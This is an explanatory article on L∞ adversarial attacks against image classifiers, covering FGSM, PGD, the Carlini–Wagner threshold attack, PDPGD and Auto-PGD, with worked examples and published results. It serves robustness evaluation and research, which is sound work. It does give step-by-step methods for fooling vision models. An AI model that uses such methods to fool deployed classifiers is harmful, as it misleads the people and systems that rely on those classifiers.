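# Shrinking perturbation budgets and loss functions in L∞ adversarial attacks on image classifiers

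## Adversarial images and the per-pixel budget

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give the wrong answer. The change to an image can be too faint for a person to see, even when it turns the model's label from correct to absurd. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled them "ostrich", and they fooled every network they studied on every image they tried.

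An attack is a procedure that builds adversarial images. To compare attacks, researchers measure how much an image has changed, most commonly by the largest change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm. An attack's budget is the upper limit on that change. Some attacks fix the budget and look for any image within it that the classifier gets wrong, while others look for the smallest budget at which such an image exists. Both search a space of thousands of dimensions, and much of their success depends on which function guides the search and how the budget is handled along the way.

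### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three for every point, one each for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. In this literature, "pixel" often means one of these numbers rather than the whole point. Inception v3, a Google network that appears in several early attack papers, takes images of 299 by 299 points, or 268,203 numbers.

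The classifier passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned during training and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

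The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. In this example, it is 1 if the first class is the true one. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

Random noise is a poor way to make a classifier misread an image, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero with adversarial changes that had a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

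### The L∞ norm and the budget

Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to its pixel values. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|),

and the budget ε is the largest value that an attack may let it take. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it in just these terms: each pixel may change by up to the limit, and any number of pixels may change. Geometrically, the permitted images fill a box around the original that extends ε in each direction along every axis.

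Papers often write budgets in 255ths because image files store brightness in steps of that size. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is eight brightness levels, so a pixel stored as 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. At 4/255, about 0.016, the same pixel has to stay between 116 and 124. Some older papers keep the 0-to-255 scale and write 8/255 as ε = 8.

A change much smaller than 1/255 may vanish when the image is saved. Most attacks ignore this and treat pixel values as continuous. Carlini and Wagner also treated them as continuous during the search, but then rounded every pixel to the nearest level and counted only the attacks that still succeeded. Their perturbations were small enough for the rounding to matter, which was rarely the case in earlier work with larger budgets of around 0.1.

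The main alternative is the L2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which measures straight-line distance and so allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. L∞ limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attack can change every pixel by the maximum amount.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives a common reason for preferring L∞, namely that it admits the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. This is true geometrically, since a perturbation whose L2 norm is at most ε never changes any pixel by more than ε, but it has no bearing on whether ε reflects what people notice. Carlini and Wagner thought that no such norm perfectly measured how similar two images look to people, and declined to say which was best.

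### Two ways of posing the problem

The two kinds of attack solve two different optimisation problems. With y for the true label and L for a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the image, they are:

Fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖∞ over δ, subject to the label of x + δ differing from y.

In both problems, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to pose the minimum-norm problem, using the L2 norm and a wrong label chosen in advance. The version above follows Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

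Solving the minimum-norm problem gives more information than solving the fixed-budget problem. If the true minimum for an image is 0.02, a fixed-budget attack can succeed at every ε from 0.02 up, and at none below. In practice, nobody knows the true minimum for a large network. An attack that returns a perturbation of 0.025 shows that the minimum is at most 0.025, but the true value could be the same or much smaller. A brute-force approach to the minimum-norm problem is to run a fixed-budget attack at a series of budgets and keep the smallest that works.

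The first problem uses a loss because misclassification, the attacker's goal, is a yes-or-no outcome with no slope to follow. A small change to the image almost always leaves the predicted label the same, so it doesn't show which direction to move in. Attacks therefore increase a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Cross-entropy has flaws of its own. To increase the loss, the attack needs its gradient, meaning its slope with respect to each pixel value. A white-box attack computes the gradient directly from the model's weights, which takes about one backward pass through the network.

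An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. *NERO-Net* (2026) describes a small change in method between the two, from maximising the loss for the true class to minimising the loss for the target class. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class that the model rated least likely. They did this because ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. Their targeted attack produced errors on the order of mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

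Targets are useful even to an attacker who does not care which wrong class the classifier chooses. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can run a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image, which is slower than a single untargeted run but often more accurate. Scionis and colleagues use the target only to guide the search, and count any misclassification found along the way as a success.

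### One step along the signs

The simplest L∞ attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The adversarial image is therefore

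x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces every entry of the gradient by +1 or −1. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Each term contributes ε|gᵢ|, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. A pixel with a tiny slope moves just as far as a pixel with a steep one, since under L∞ the extra movement is free.

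Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the rise grows with the number of pixel values. If there are n values and their slopes have average size m, the rise is εmn. The budget ε does not depend on n, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. They proposed this as the explanation of why adversarial examples exist. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the method drove a shallow softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper maxout network to 89.4%.

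### A classifier with three pixels

For a linear classifier the straight-line approximation is exact. Take one with two classes and three pixels, whose margin is

m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + b

for some constant b, and suppose that the margin of a given image is 0.4. Ignore the limits of the pixel range.

The attacker wants to lower the margin, so every pixel should move against the sign of its weight. The first goes down by ε, the second up by ε and the third down by ε. The margin falls by 2ε + ε + ε = 4ε, and it reaches zero when ε = 0.1. So the smallest successful budget is 0.1. (At exactly 0.1 the two classes tie, and any excess at all tips the image over.)

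Other perturbations use the per-pixel budget less effectively. Bringing the margin to zero by changing only the first pixel, which has the largest weight, takes a change of 0.2. The perturbation that does so with the smallest L2 norm is proportional to the weights, about (−0.133, +0.067, −0.067). Its L2 norm is 0.163, compared with 0.173 for the L∞ solution, but it needs a per-pixel budget of 0.133. Random noise usually fails at a budget of 0.1. Only one of the eight ways to move three pixels up or down by that amount brings the margin to zero, and the average change in the margin across all eight is zero.

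With w for the list of weights, no perturbation within a budget of ε can change a linear margin by more than ε‖w‖₁, and the sign step achieves exactly that. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, show this shift for a general linear model. Setting it equal to the margin gives the smallest budget:

ε* = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁,

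the margin divided by the L1 norm of its gradient. In the example that is 0.4 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.1.

With more than two classes, there is one such ratio for every wrong class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes them all and moves the image toward the class with the smallest ratio, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a class whose logit trails by 0.4 with a gradient norm of 4 is 0.1 away, while one that trails by 0.5 with a gradient norm of 10 is 0.05 away.

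For a real network, the rule gives only an estimate, because the gradient changes as the image changes. DeepFool therefore takes the step the rule prescribes, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Its inventors observed that the perturbations were very small, but the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest ones.

### Many small steps

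*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that consist of flat pieces joined at creases, as many modern ones do. It tested the assumption in Goodfellow's explanation that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same flat piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction, which the paper takes as refuting the assumption. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the target class's logit along the line from an image to the adversarial example their own attack had found, for 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 small photographs, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a path can have many slight bends and still run roughly straight. The bends still make the gradient at the original image an unreliable guide to how the network behaves on the far side of the box.

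The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and look again after each one. This is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where α is a step size smaller than the budget and the gradient comes from the current image xₜ. The clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range, and likewise any pixel that has left the range of valid brightness. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel that began at 120 and has climbed to 130 goes back to 128. A pixel that began at 3 can fall only to 0, although the budget alone would have let it go to −5. Kurakin and colleagues moved every pixel by one level per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which for a budget of 8 is ten, enough to reach the edge of the box with a little to spare.

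Clipping is what projection amounts to under L∞: it finds the nearest point in the box. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a general method for optimisation under constraints, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is the one above. The difference is the starting point, which is no longer the original image but a random one inside the box:

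x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

A random start lets the attacker run PGD several times from different places and keep the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses 20 steps of 0.25ε each with three restarts, and takes the worst outcome for the classifier on each image. Twenty such steps cover a distance of 5ε per pixel, and the box is 2ε wide, so a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction can still reach the other side. Users rarely write these attacks themselves. Kim (2020) packaged the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD in *Torchattacks*, a software library where each takes one line to set up.

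On the three-pixel classifier, the iterative methods do no better than FGSM because the gradient is the same everywhere. With a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025, the basic iterative method takes four steps to reach the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one. PGD also reaches that corner from any starting point, given enough steps. The methods give different results only where the function curves.

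### What "local minimum" means here

The terminology is inconsistent. The fixed-budget problem is to maximize a loss, but the standard method is called projected gradient descent, because maximizing a loss is the same as minimizing its negative. Attacks that use the margin minimize it directly. As a result, some papers refer to local maxima and others to local minima when describing the same difficulty.

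Strictly, a local minimum is a point from which no small permitted move lowers the loss. Papers on adversarial attacks also use the term for any point where the search stalls before the classifier has made a mistake. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which catalogues ways attacks go wrong, counts flat regions among its bad local minima, although there may be a way to lower the loss from a flat region that the gradient doesn't reveal. Carlini and Wagner describe one way a flat region can arise. If an attack lets its working values drift outside the valid range and clips them only when it evaluates the loss, the gradient for a pixel far past the maximum is exactly zero. The pixel then stays where it is, even if bringing it back would help.

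Attackers usually guard against poor local optima by restarting from different points. Carlini and Wagner restarted their attack from several random points near the original image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many distinct points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed L∞ box, but the final losses were closely bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

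That reading was reasonable, but the experiment showed only that restarts of one method, maximizing one loss, reach similar loss values. The researchers partly acknowledged this limit, granting that isolated higher maxima might exist that the method never finds. High cross-entropy is also only a proxy for a wrong label, so similar loss values across restarts don't establish how many images an attack with a different loss could cause the classifier to mislabel.

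### Why anyone builds stronger attacks

A successful attack proves that an adversarial image exists within the budget, but a failed attack proves very little, because the image may be safe or the search may have stalled. Scionis and colleagues make this point about robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A high figure can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the figure alone. In principle, an evaluator could prove that no adversarial image exists within the budget, but *NERO-Net* notes that exact computation is usually intractable, so most evaluations rely on attacks.

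Measured attack success rates can greatly understate how vulnerable a network is. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks that succeeded on every image despite the defence.

Honest defences look better under weak attacks too. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255:

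| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

Attacks built on surrogate losses are known to overestimate robustness, according to *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Both papers list heuristics developed in response, such as restarts, varying step sizes and carefully chosen starting points, and both argue that practice has drifted from theory as a result.

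Weak attacks overstate the robustness of some models more than others, which can change how the models rank. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ran PGD on 42 image models at a very small L∞ budget, 0.375/255, with 10 steps and then with 100. The increase in steps lowered the measured robustness of ViT-B/16 by 27.7 percentage points, but lowered that of DINO ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture but different training, by only 1.7 points.

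## Shrinking the budget with a penalty

Gradient descent cannot work directly with the yes-or-no condition in the minimum-norm problem. A penalty method replaces the condition with a term in the objective that stays positive until the label changes. Szegedy and colleagues did this for the L2 norm. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner tried the same for L∞, found that it hardly worked, and switched to a threshold that they lowered in stages.

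Their starting point for any norm is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The attack is targeted, and f is zero once the classifier gives the target label and positive until then. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and chose the one that equals the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if that difference is negative.

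The constant c sets the weight of f against the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the minimum is at or near the original image and the label never changes. If c is too large, the search moves straight towards the target class, and the perturbation's size has almost no effect on it. When Carlini and Wagner tested values of c on MNIST with the L2 norm, the attack rarely succeeded with c below about 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but with larger perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a result within 5% of the best c's result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time, so in their attacks they search for the smallest c that works.

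### Why the direct formula oscillates

With the L∞ norm, the objective becomes c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞. The gradient of the norm is +1 or −1 at the pixel with the largest change and zero at all others.

Suppose that one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The L∞ norm is 0.50, and penalizing it reduces only the first change, while minimizing f may well increase the second. After one step, the first change might be 0.49 and the second 0.51. The penalty now reduces only the second, and the next step can return the changes to 0.50 and 0.49. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent quickly got stuck oscillating between two poor solutions in this way.

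The formula itself is not at fault, as the three-pixel classifier shows. After a perturbation its margin is 0.4 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃, and with only two classes f is that margin, or zero if the margin is negative. A largest change of t can lower the margin to 0.4 − 4t at best. The objective is then

c(0.4 − 4t) + t = 0.4c + (1 − 4c)t

for t up to 0.1. For any c above 0.25 this falls until t reaches 0.1, which is the correct answer. For any c below 0.25 the minimum is at t = 0, the unaltered image.

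So a perfect solver would have no trouble, but gradient descent does because each step restrains only one pixel. With three pixels and small enough steps, it would probably still reach the answer, slowly. In a full-sized photograph, each step would restrain one pixel value out of hundreds of thousands while f pushed on the rest.

### A threshold on every pixel

The replacement penalises every change above a threshold τ:

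minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ).

The penalty now pulls every pixel beyond the threshold back towards it with equal strength and has no effect on pixels within it. In the example above, with τ at 0.45, the penalty pulls back both the 0.50 and the 0.49.

The paper's formula has δᵢ where this one has |δᵢ|, which can only be a slip. Without the absolute value, darkening a pixel would add no penalty. On the three-pixel classifier, the attack could lower the first pixel by 0.2 and bring the margin to zero with no penalty at any threshold. The paper's stopping test also lacks the absolute value, so the loop would keep lowering τ forever. But *carlini.py* (Carlini, 2016), an adapted copy of the released L∞ attack, does take the absolute difference between the new image and the original before subtracting τ. Two reimplementations do the same: *attack_cw.py*, which builds on the released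 code, and a PyTorch version by Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*.

The attack in the paper then runs as follows.

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very low value.
2. Minimise the objective by gradient descent. If this fails, double c and try again, and give up if c passes a fixed limit.
3. If every change in the resulting image is smaller than τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and go back to step 2, starting from that image.
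4. Otherwise stop, and return the last image that passed.

At the start the threshold has no effect, because no pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by more than 1. The first stage therefore only searches for an image that the classifier assigns the target label. Later stages keep that label while shrinking the box allowed for the changes. Unlike PGD, the attack does not project the image back into the box, so the image can leave it during a stage as long as it is back inside by the end.

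Starting each stage from the previous image, called a warm start, saves a great deal of computation because that image already has the target label and none of its changes exceeds the new threshold by more than about a tenth of the old one. Carlini and Wagner report that, with the warm start, the attack takes about as long as their L2 attack run from a single starting point. The drawback is that all the stages depend on the first. If the first image lies in a region where no very small perturbation exists, later stages may reach only the smallest perturbation in that region.

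### How the code resets the threshold

Starting τ at 1 and repeatedly multiplying it by 0.9 wastes stages when the first image is already close to the original. After each successful stage, Villalba and *attack_cw.py* avoid this by lowering τ to the largest change actually made, if that is smaller, before multiplying by 0.9. If the first stage changes no pixel by more than 0.13, the next threshold is 0.117. The paper's schedule would need 21 reductions to get below that. Both programs stop once τ falls to 1/256, about one brightness level.

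They differ from the paper and from each other in less obvious ways. Villalba carries c over from stage to stage, so c can double only about 30 times in the whole run before passing the limit of two million. In *attack_cw.py*, the outer loop searches over c, multiplying it by ten until the attack succeeds and then bisecting, and the inner loop runs through a series of thresholds for each c. The adapted copy in *carlini.py* has no schedule. It holds τ at 0.3 and raises c tenfold after a failure, which makes it closer to a fixed-budget attack than a minimum-norm one.

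Both reimplementations also loosen the stopping rule by counting a stage as a success if the image gets the wrong label, without checking that every change is below τ. This does little harm in *attack_cw.py*, which keeps track of the best distance in the whole run. Villalba's code overwrites the saved image after each stage, so a late stage could in principle replace a close image with a more distant one. Anyone comparing published results for "the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack" should probably check which program produced them.

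### The schedule on three pixels

Under the paper's schedule, τ is 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109 after 21 reductions and 0.9²² ≈ 0.098 after 22. The three-pixel classifier's minimum of 0.1 lies between these two values.

The attack still succeeds at a threshold of 0.109. Some images have the target label and no change above the threshold, so both terms of the objective can be zero, and any positive c works. The penalty is flat below the threshold, so it does not reduce the changes further, and the largest change in the image may be anything from 0.1 to 0.109.

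At a threshold of 0.098, no image in the box has the target label, because even moving all three pixels to the threshold leaves a margin of about 0.006. Pushing the first pixel past the threshold lowers c · f by 2c per unit and raises the penalty by 1 per unit, so while c is below 0.5, the minimum stays inside the box and the label doesn't change. The attack then doubles c. Once c is above 0.5, the first pixel moves to about 0.1015, which changes the label but puts that pixel above the threshold. The loop therefore stops and returns the image from the previous stage, whose largest change may be about 9% above the optimum.

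The image the rule just discarded, at 0.1015, may well be the better of the two. A program that records every misclassified image it finds would keep it.

A reduction factor closer to 1 narrows the gap but takes more stages. For the same classifier:

| Factor | Last successful τ | Excess over 0.1 | Largest possible excess | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1094 | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23 |
| 0.95 | 0.1047 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 46 |
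| 0.99 | 0.1001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 231 |

The 0.1% in the last row is luck, because one of the thresholds falls just above 0.1. The fourth column gives a bound that holds for any image. With a factor of 0.9, if a stage at τ succeeds and the next one is impossible, the optimum lies between 0.9τ and τ, so the excess is at most 1/0.9 − 1, or 11.1%. A factor of 0.99 makes this bound eleven times smaller but requires ten times as many stages. According to the comments in *carlini.py*, a larger factor gives better results. Every setting is described as a trade between strength and speed in the notes to the released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016).

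The extra precision matters more when the perturbation is larger. If the true minimum is 4/255, an excess of 11% is less than half a brightness level, and rounding to whole levels may erase it. On MNIST, where typical perturbations are around 0.16, the same excess is four or five levels.

All these bounds assume that each stage succeeds whenever success is possible. That is reasonable for a linear classifier, but with a deep network, gradient descent can fail at a threshold where a suitable image exists, and the first such failure ends the search. No choice of factor prevents this, and adding stages creates more chances of failure.

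### How the attack compared with a search over ε

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They compared it with FGSM and with the basic iterative method, which they call iterative gradient sign. Both methods need a fixed budget, so Carlini and Wagner searched over ε for each image. The iterative method used a step size of 1/256.

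The attacks were targeted, except in one ImageNet comparison that accepted any wrong label. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tried a random wrong class, and also every wrong class in turn to find the easiest and the hardest. For ImageNet they tried a random class and the class that the network rated least likely. The figures below are mean L∞ perturbations, with the success rate in brackets where it is below 100%:

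| Dataset and target | Threshold attack | Iterative gradient sign | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 | none (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.015 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
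| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

The L∞ attack improves greatly on FGSM when the target is hard to reach, but its improvement on iterative gradient sign is mostly small. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the difference between 0.013 and 0.014 is about a quarter of a brightness level, less than a single 10% step of the τ schedule. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found smaller perturbations, which contradicts the paper's general statement that the new attacks found closer images on every dataset and in every norm. The table better supports the paper's more specific claim about L∞, that the perturbations were comparable in quality to earlier work and the success rate was higher. However, the success rate was no higher on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where iterative gradient sign also succeeded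 every time.

On ImageNet, the threshold attack has a clear lead when the target is the least likely class, with a mean perturbation of 0.01 against 0.03 for iterative gradient sign, or roughly 2.6 brightness levels against 7.7. The comparison slightly favors iterative gradient sign, because the means cover only successful attacks and it failed on 2% of images. When any wrong label counted as success, all three methods averaged 0.004, or about one brightness level. No smaller change survives rounding, so this comparison can't distinguish the methods.

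The threshold attack was about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign. Carlini and Wagner did not give exact times because they had parallelized only some of the attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. The slowdown hardly matters to an attacker with one image to alter, but it is a fairly strong reason for an evaluator with thousands of images and several models to use a plain search over ε instead.

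### Learning the weight during the search

Much of the computation comes from nesting, because each threshold requires testing at least one value of c, and each test takes a full run of gradient descent. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, removed the nesting by adjusting the weight after every gradient step. In optimisation, the "primal" variable is the one being solved for, here the perturbation, and the "dual" variable is the weight on the constraint.

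They describe the search as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖∞ + λ₂ log(1 + eᵐ),

where m is the margin. The second term is a smooth stand-in for the misclassification condition, and it shrinks as the margin falls. The other player chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which are positive and add up to 1. Their ratio λ₂/λ₁ does the job of c. This player ignores the smooth stand-in and goes by the actual label.

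One iteration goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the logistic term at the current image and take a step that lowers it.
2. Shrink the perturbation with a proximal step, explained below, and clip the image to the valid pixel range.
3. If the classifier still gives the correct label, raise λ₂ relative to λ₁. If it gives a wrong one, lower λ₂.
4. If the new image is misclassified and its perturbation is no larger than the best so far, save it.

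While the classifier labels the image correctly, the weight on misclassification grows and the image moves towards the decision boundary. Once the image crosses the boundary, the weight falls and the perturbation shrinks until the label is correct again. The search then moves back and forth across the boundary, finding smaller successful perturbations. It doesn't need to test whether a particular c works, so there is no loop over c. There is no loop over τ either, because the L∞ norm is back in the objective.

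That would bring back the oscillation if the attack used the gradient of the norm. The proximal step avoids this. It replaces a perturbation v with the u that minimises

‖u‖∞ + ‖u − v‖₂² / 2s,

which balances a small maximum against staying close to v. The number s is the step size times the current weight on the norm. For L∞ the solution is a common ceiling: every change larger than the ceiling comes down to it, every smaller change stays as it is, and the total amount trimmed is s. (If the changes add up to less than s in the first place, they all go to zero.)

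For v = (−0.13, +0.12, −0.05) and s = 0.03, a ceiling of 0.11 trims 0.02 from the first pixel and 0.01 from the second, for a total of 0.03, and gives (−0.11, +0.11, −0.05). This reduces the two largest changes together, whereas the ordinary gradient would have reduced only the first. The amount trimmed, Σᵢ max(0, |vᵢ| − ceiling), has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's penalty. Their attack sets the threshold by a schedule and searches for a perturbation with less excess above it, but in PDPGD the weight sets the amount to trim, which determines the ceiling.

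Finding the ceiling takes little time compared with a pass through the network. In theory, proximal steps also converge faster on convex problems. Their error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain gradient steps on a norm with corners. Deep networks are not convex, so the faster rate is encouraging but not guaranteed. The game also has a theoretical weakness. Matyasko and Chau acknowledge that its two players optimise different functions, which guarantees only a weak kind of equilibrium.

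Matyasko and Chau ran 500 iterations from each random start, and then another 500 to refine the best result. For comparison, they gave Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack nine values of c with 10,000 iterations each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with one ordinary and two adversarially trained networks per dataset, and averaged robust accuracy over the three networks and five budgets. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

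| Dataset | Restarts | PDPGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 10 | 27.5% | 27.4% |

Under L∞, PGD did best only on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The gains over PGD on the other two datasets are about one percentage point, although PGD fell as much as 4.2 points short of the best attack for some networks and budgets on MNIST.

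Speed is the better argument for PDPGD, at least on small images. PGD has to run again for each budget, while one PDPGD run covers all of them. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD with ten restarts lowered average accuracy to 31.2% in 1,358 seconds, while PGD with 100 restarts took 12,267 seconds and left accuracy higher. Part of that speedup comes from using a tenth of the restarts, and PGD might have done almost as well with ten. With equal restarts, the two took nearly the same time on CIFAR-10, and PDPGD was slower on Restricted ImageNet, at 38,719 seconds against 32,671.

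Matyasko and Chau ran Carlini and Wagner's attack only under L2, so their experiments do not show whether a learned weight finds smaller L∞ perturbations than the shrinking threshold does.

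## Starting with a larger budget to succeed at a smaller one

Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers its threshold until it fails, so the search determines the final budget. Measuring robust accuracy at 8/255 fixes the final budget from the start, and an attack that needs 9/255 to get an image misclassified doesn't count as a success. The search may still exceed the budget along the way, as long as the final image is within it. A few attacks deliberately look for a misclassified image under a larger budget, where one is easier to find, and then bring it back within the smaller one.

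Several of these schedules run on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it for fixed-budget attacks and made it the core of AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Croce and Hein found three faults in plain PGD, which uses the same step size throughout. With a constant step, the attack may never converge, even on a convex problem, because it can keep overshooting the best point. PGD also doesn't adjust the step size to the number of iterations. In their tests, the loss levelled off early unless the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better results. Finally, PGD doesn't check whether the loss is still rising.

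Auto-PGD starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the box. Each iteration then computes

zₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))),

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to that step's result and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is a form of momentum. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and a pixel has just risen by 4 levels to its original value. If the gradient now points down, plain PGD with this step size moves the pixel to 8 levels below that value. Auto-PGD moves it by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5 levels. Early steps are so large that a single change in the gradient's sign can move a pixel across the box, and the momentum reduces that movement.

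The attack reconsiders its step size at checkpoints, which fall after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. At each one it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

In a run of 100 iterations, the first stretch has 22 steps, so condition 1 applies if 16 or fewer of them raised the loss. PGD has no such check on progress. Condition 2 catches searches that meet the 75% rule without making progress. For example, a search may keep repeating three small rises in loss and one large fall. Its highest loss then stops increasing, so condition 2 halves the step size.

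Halving the step size lets the search settle on points that a larger step would jump over. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Without this return, the smaller steps would explore a smaller neighbourhood around wherever the last large step landed.

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its largest step for at least 220 of them, and a run of 100 for at least 22. If every checkpoint halves the step, the final step is ε/128, which is a sixteenth of a brightness level at a budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein saw the effect in their plots, where the loss rose more slowly at first but finished higher when more iterations were available.

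They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six versions had step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with and without momentum, and every attack had five runs of 100 iterations. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models when the loss was cross-entropy, and on 37 when it was the margin. The average gain was modest:

| Loss | Best constant setting overall | Auto-PGD |
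|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |

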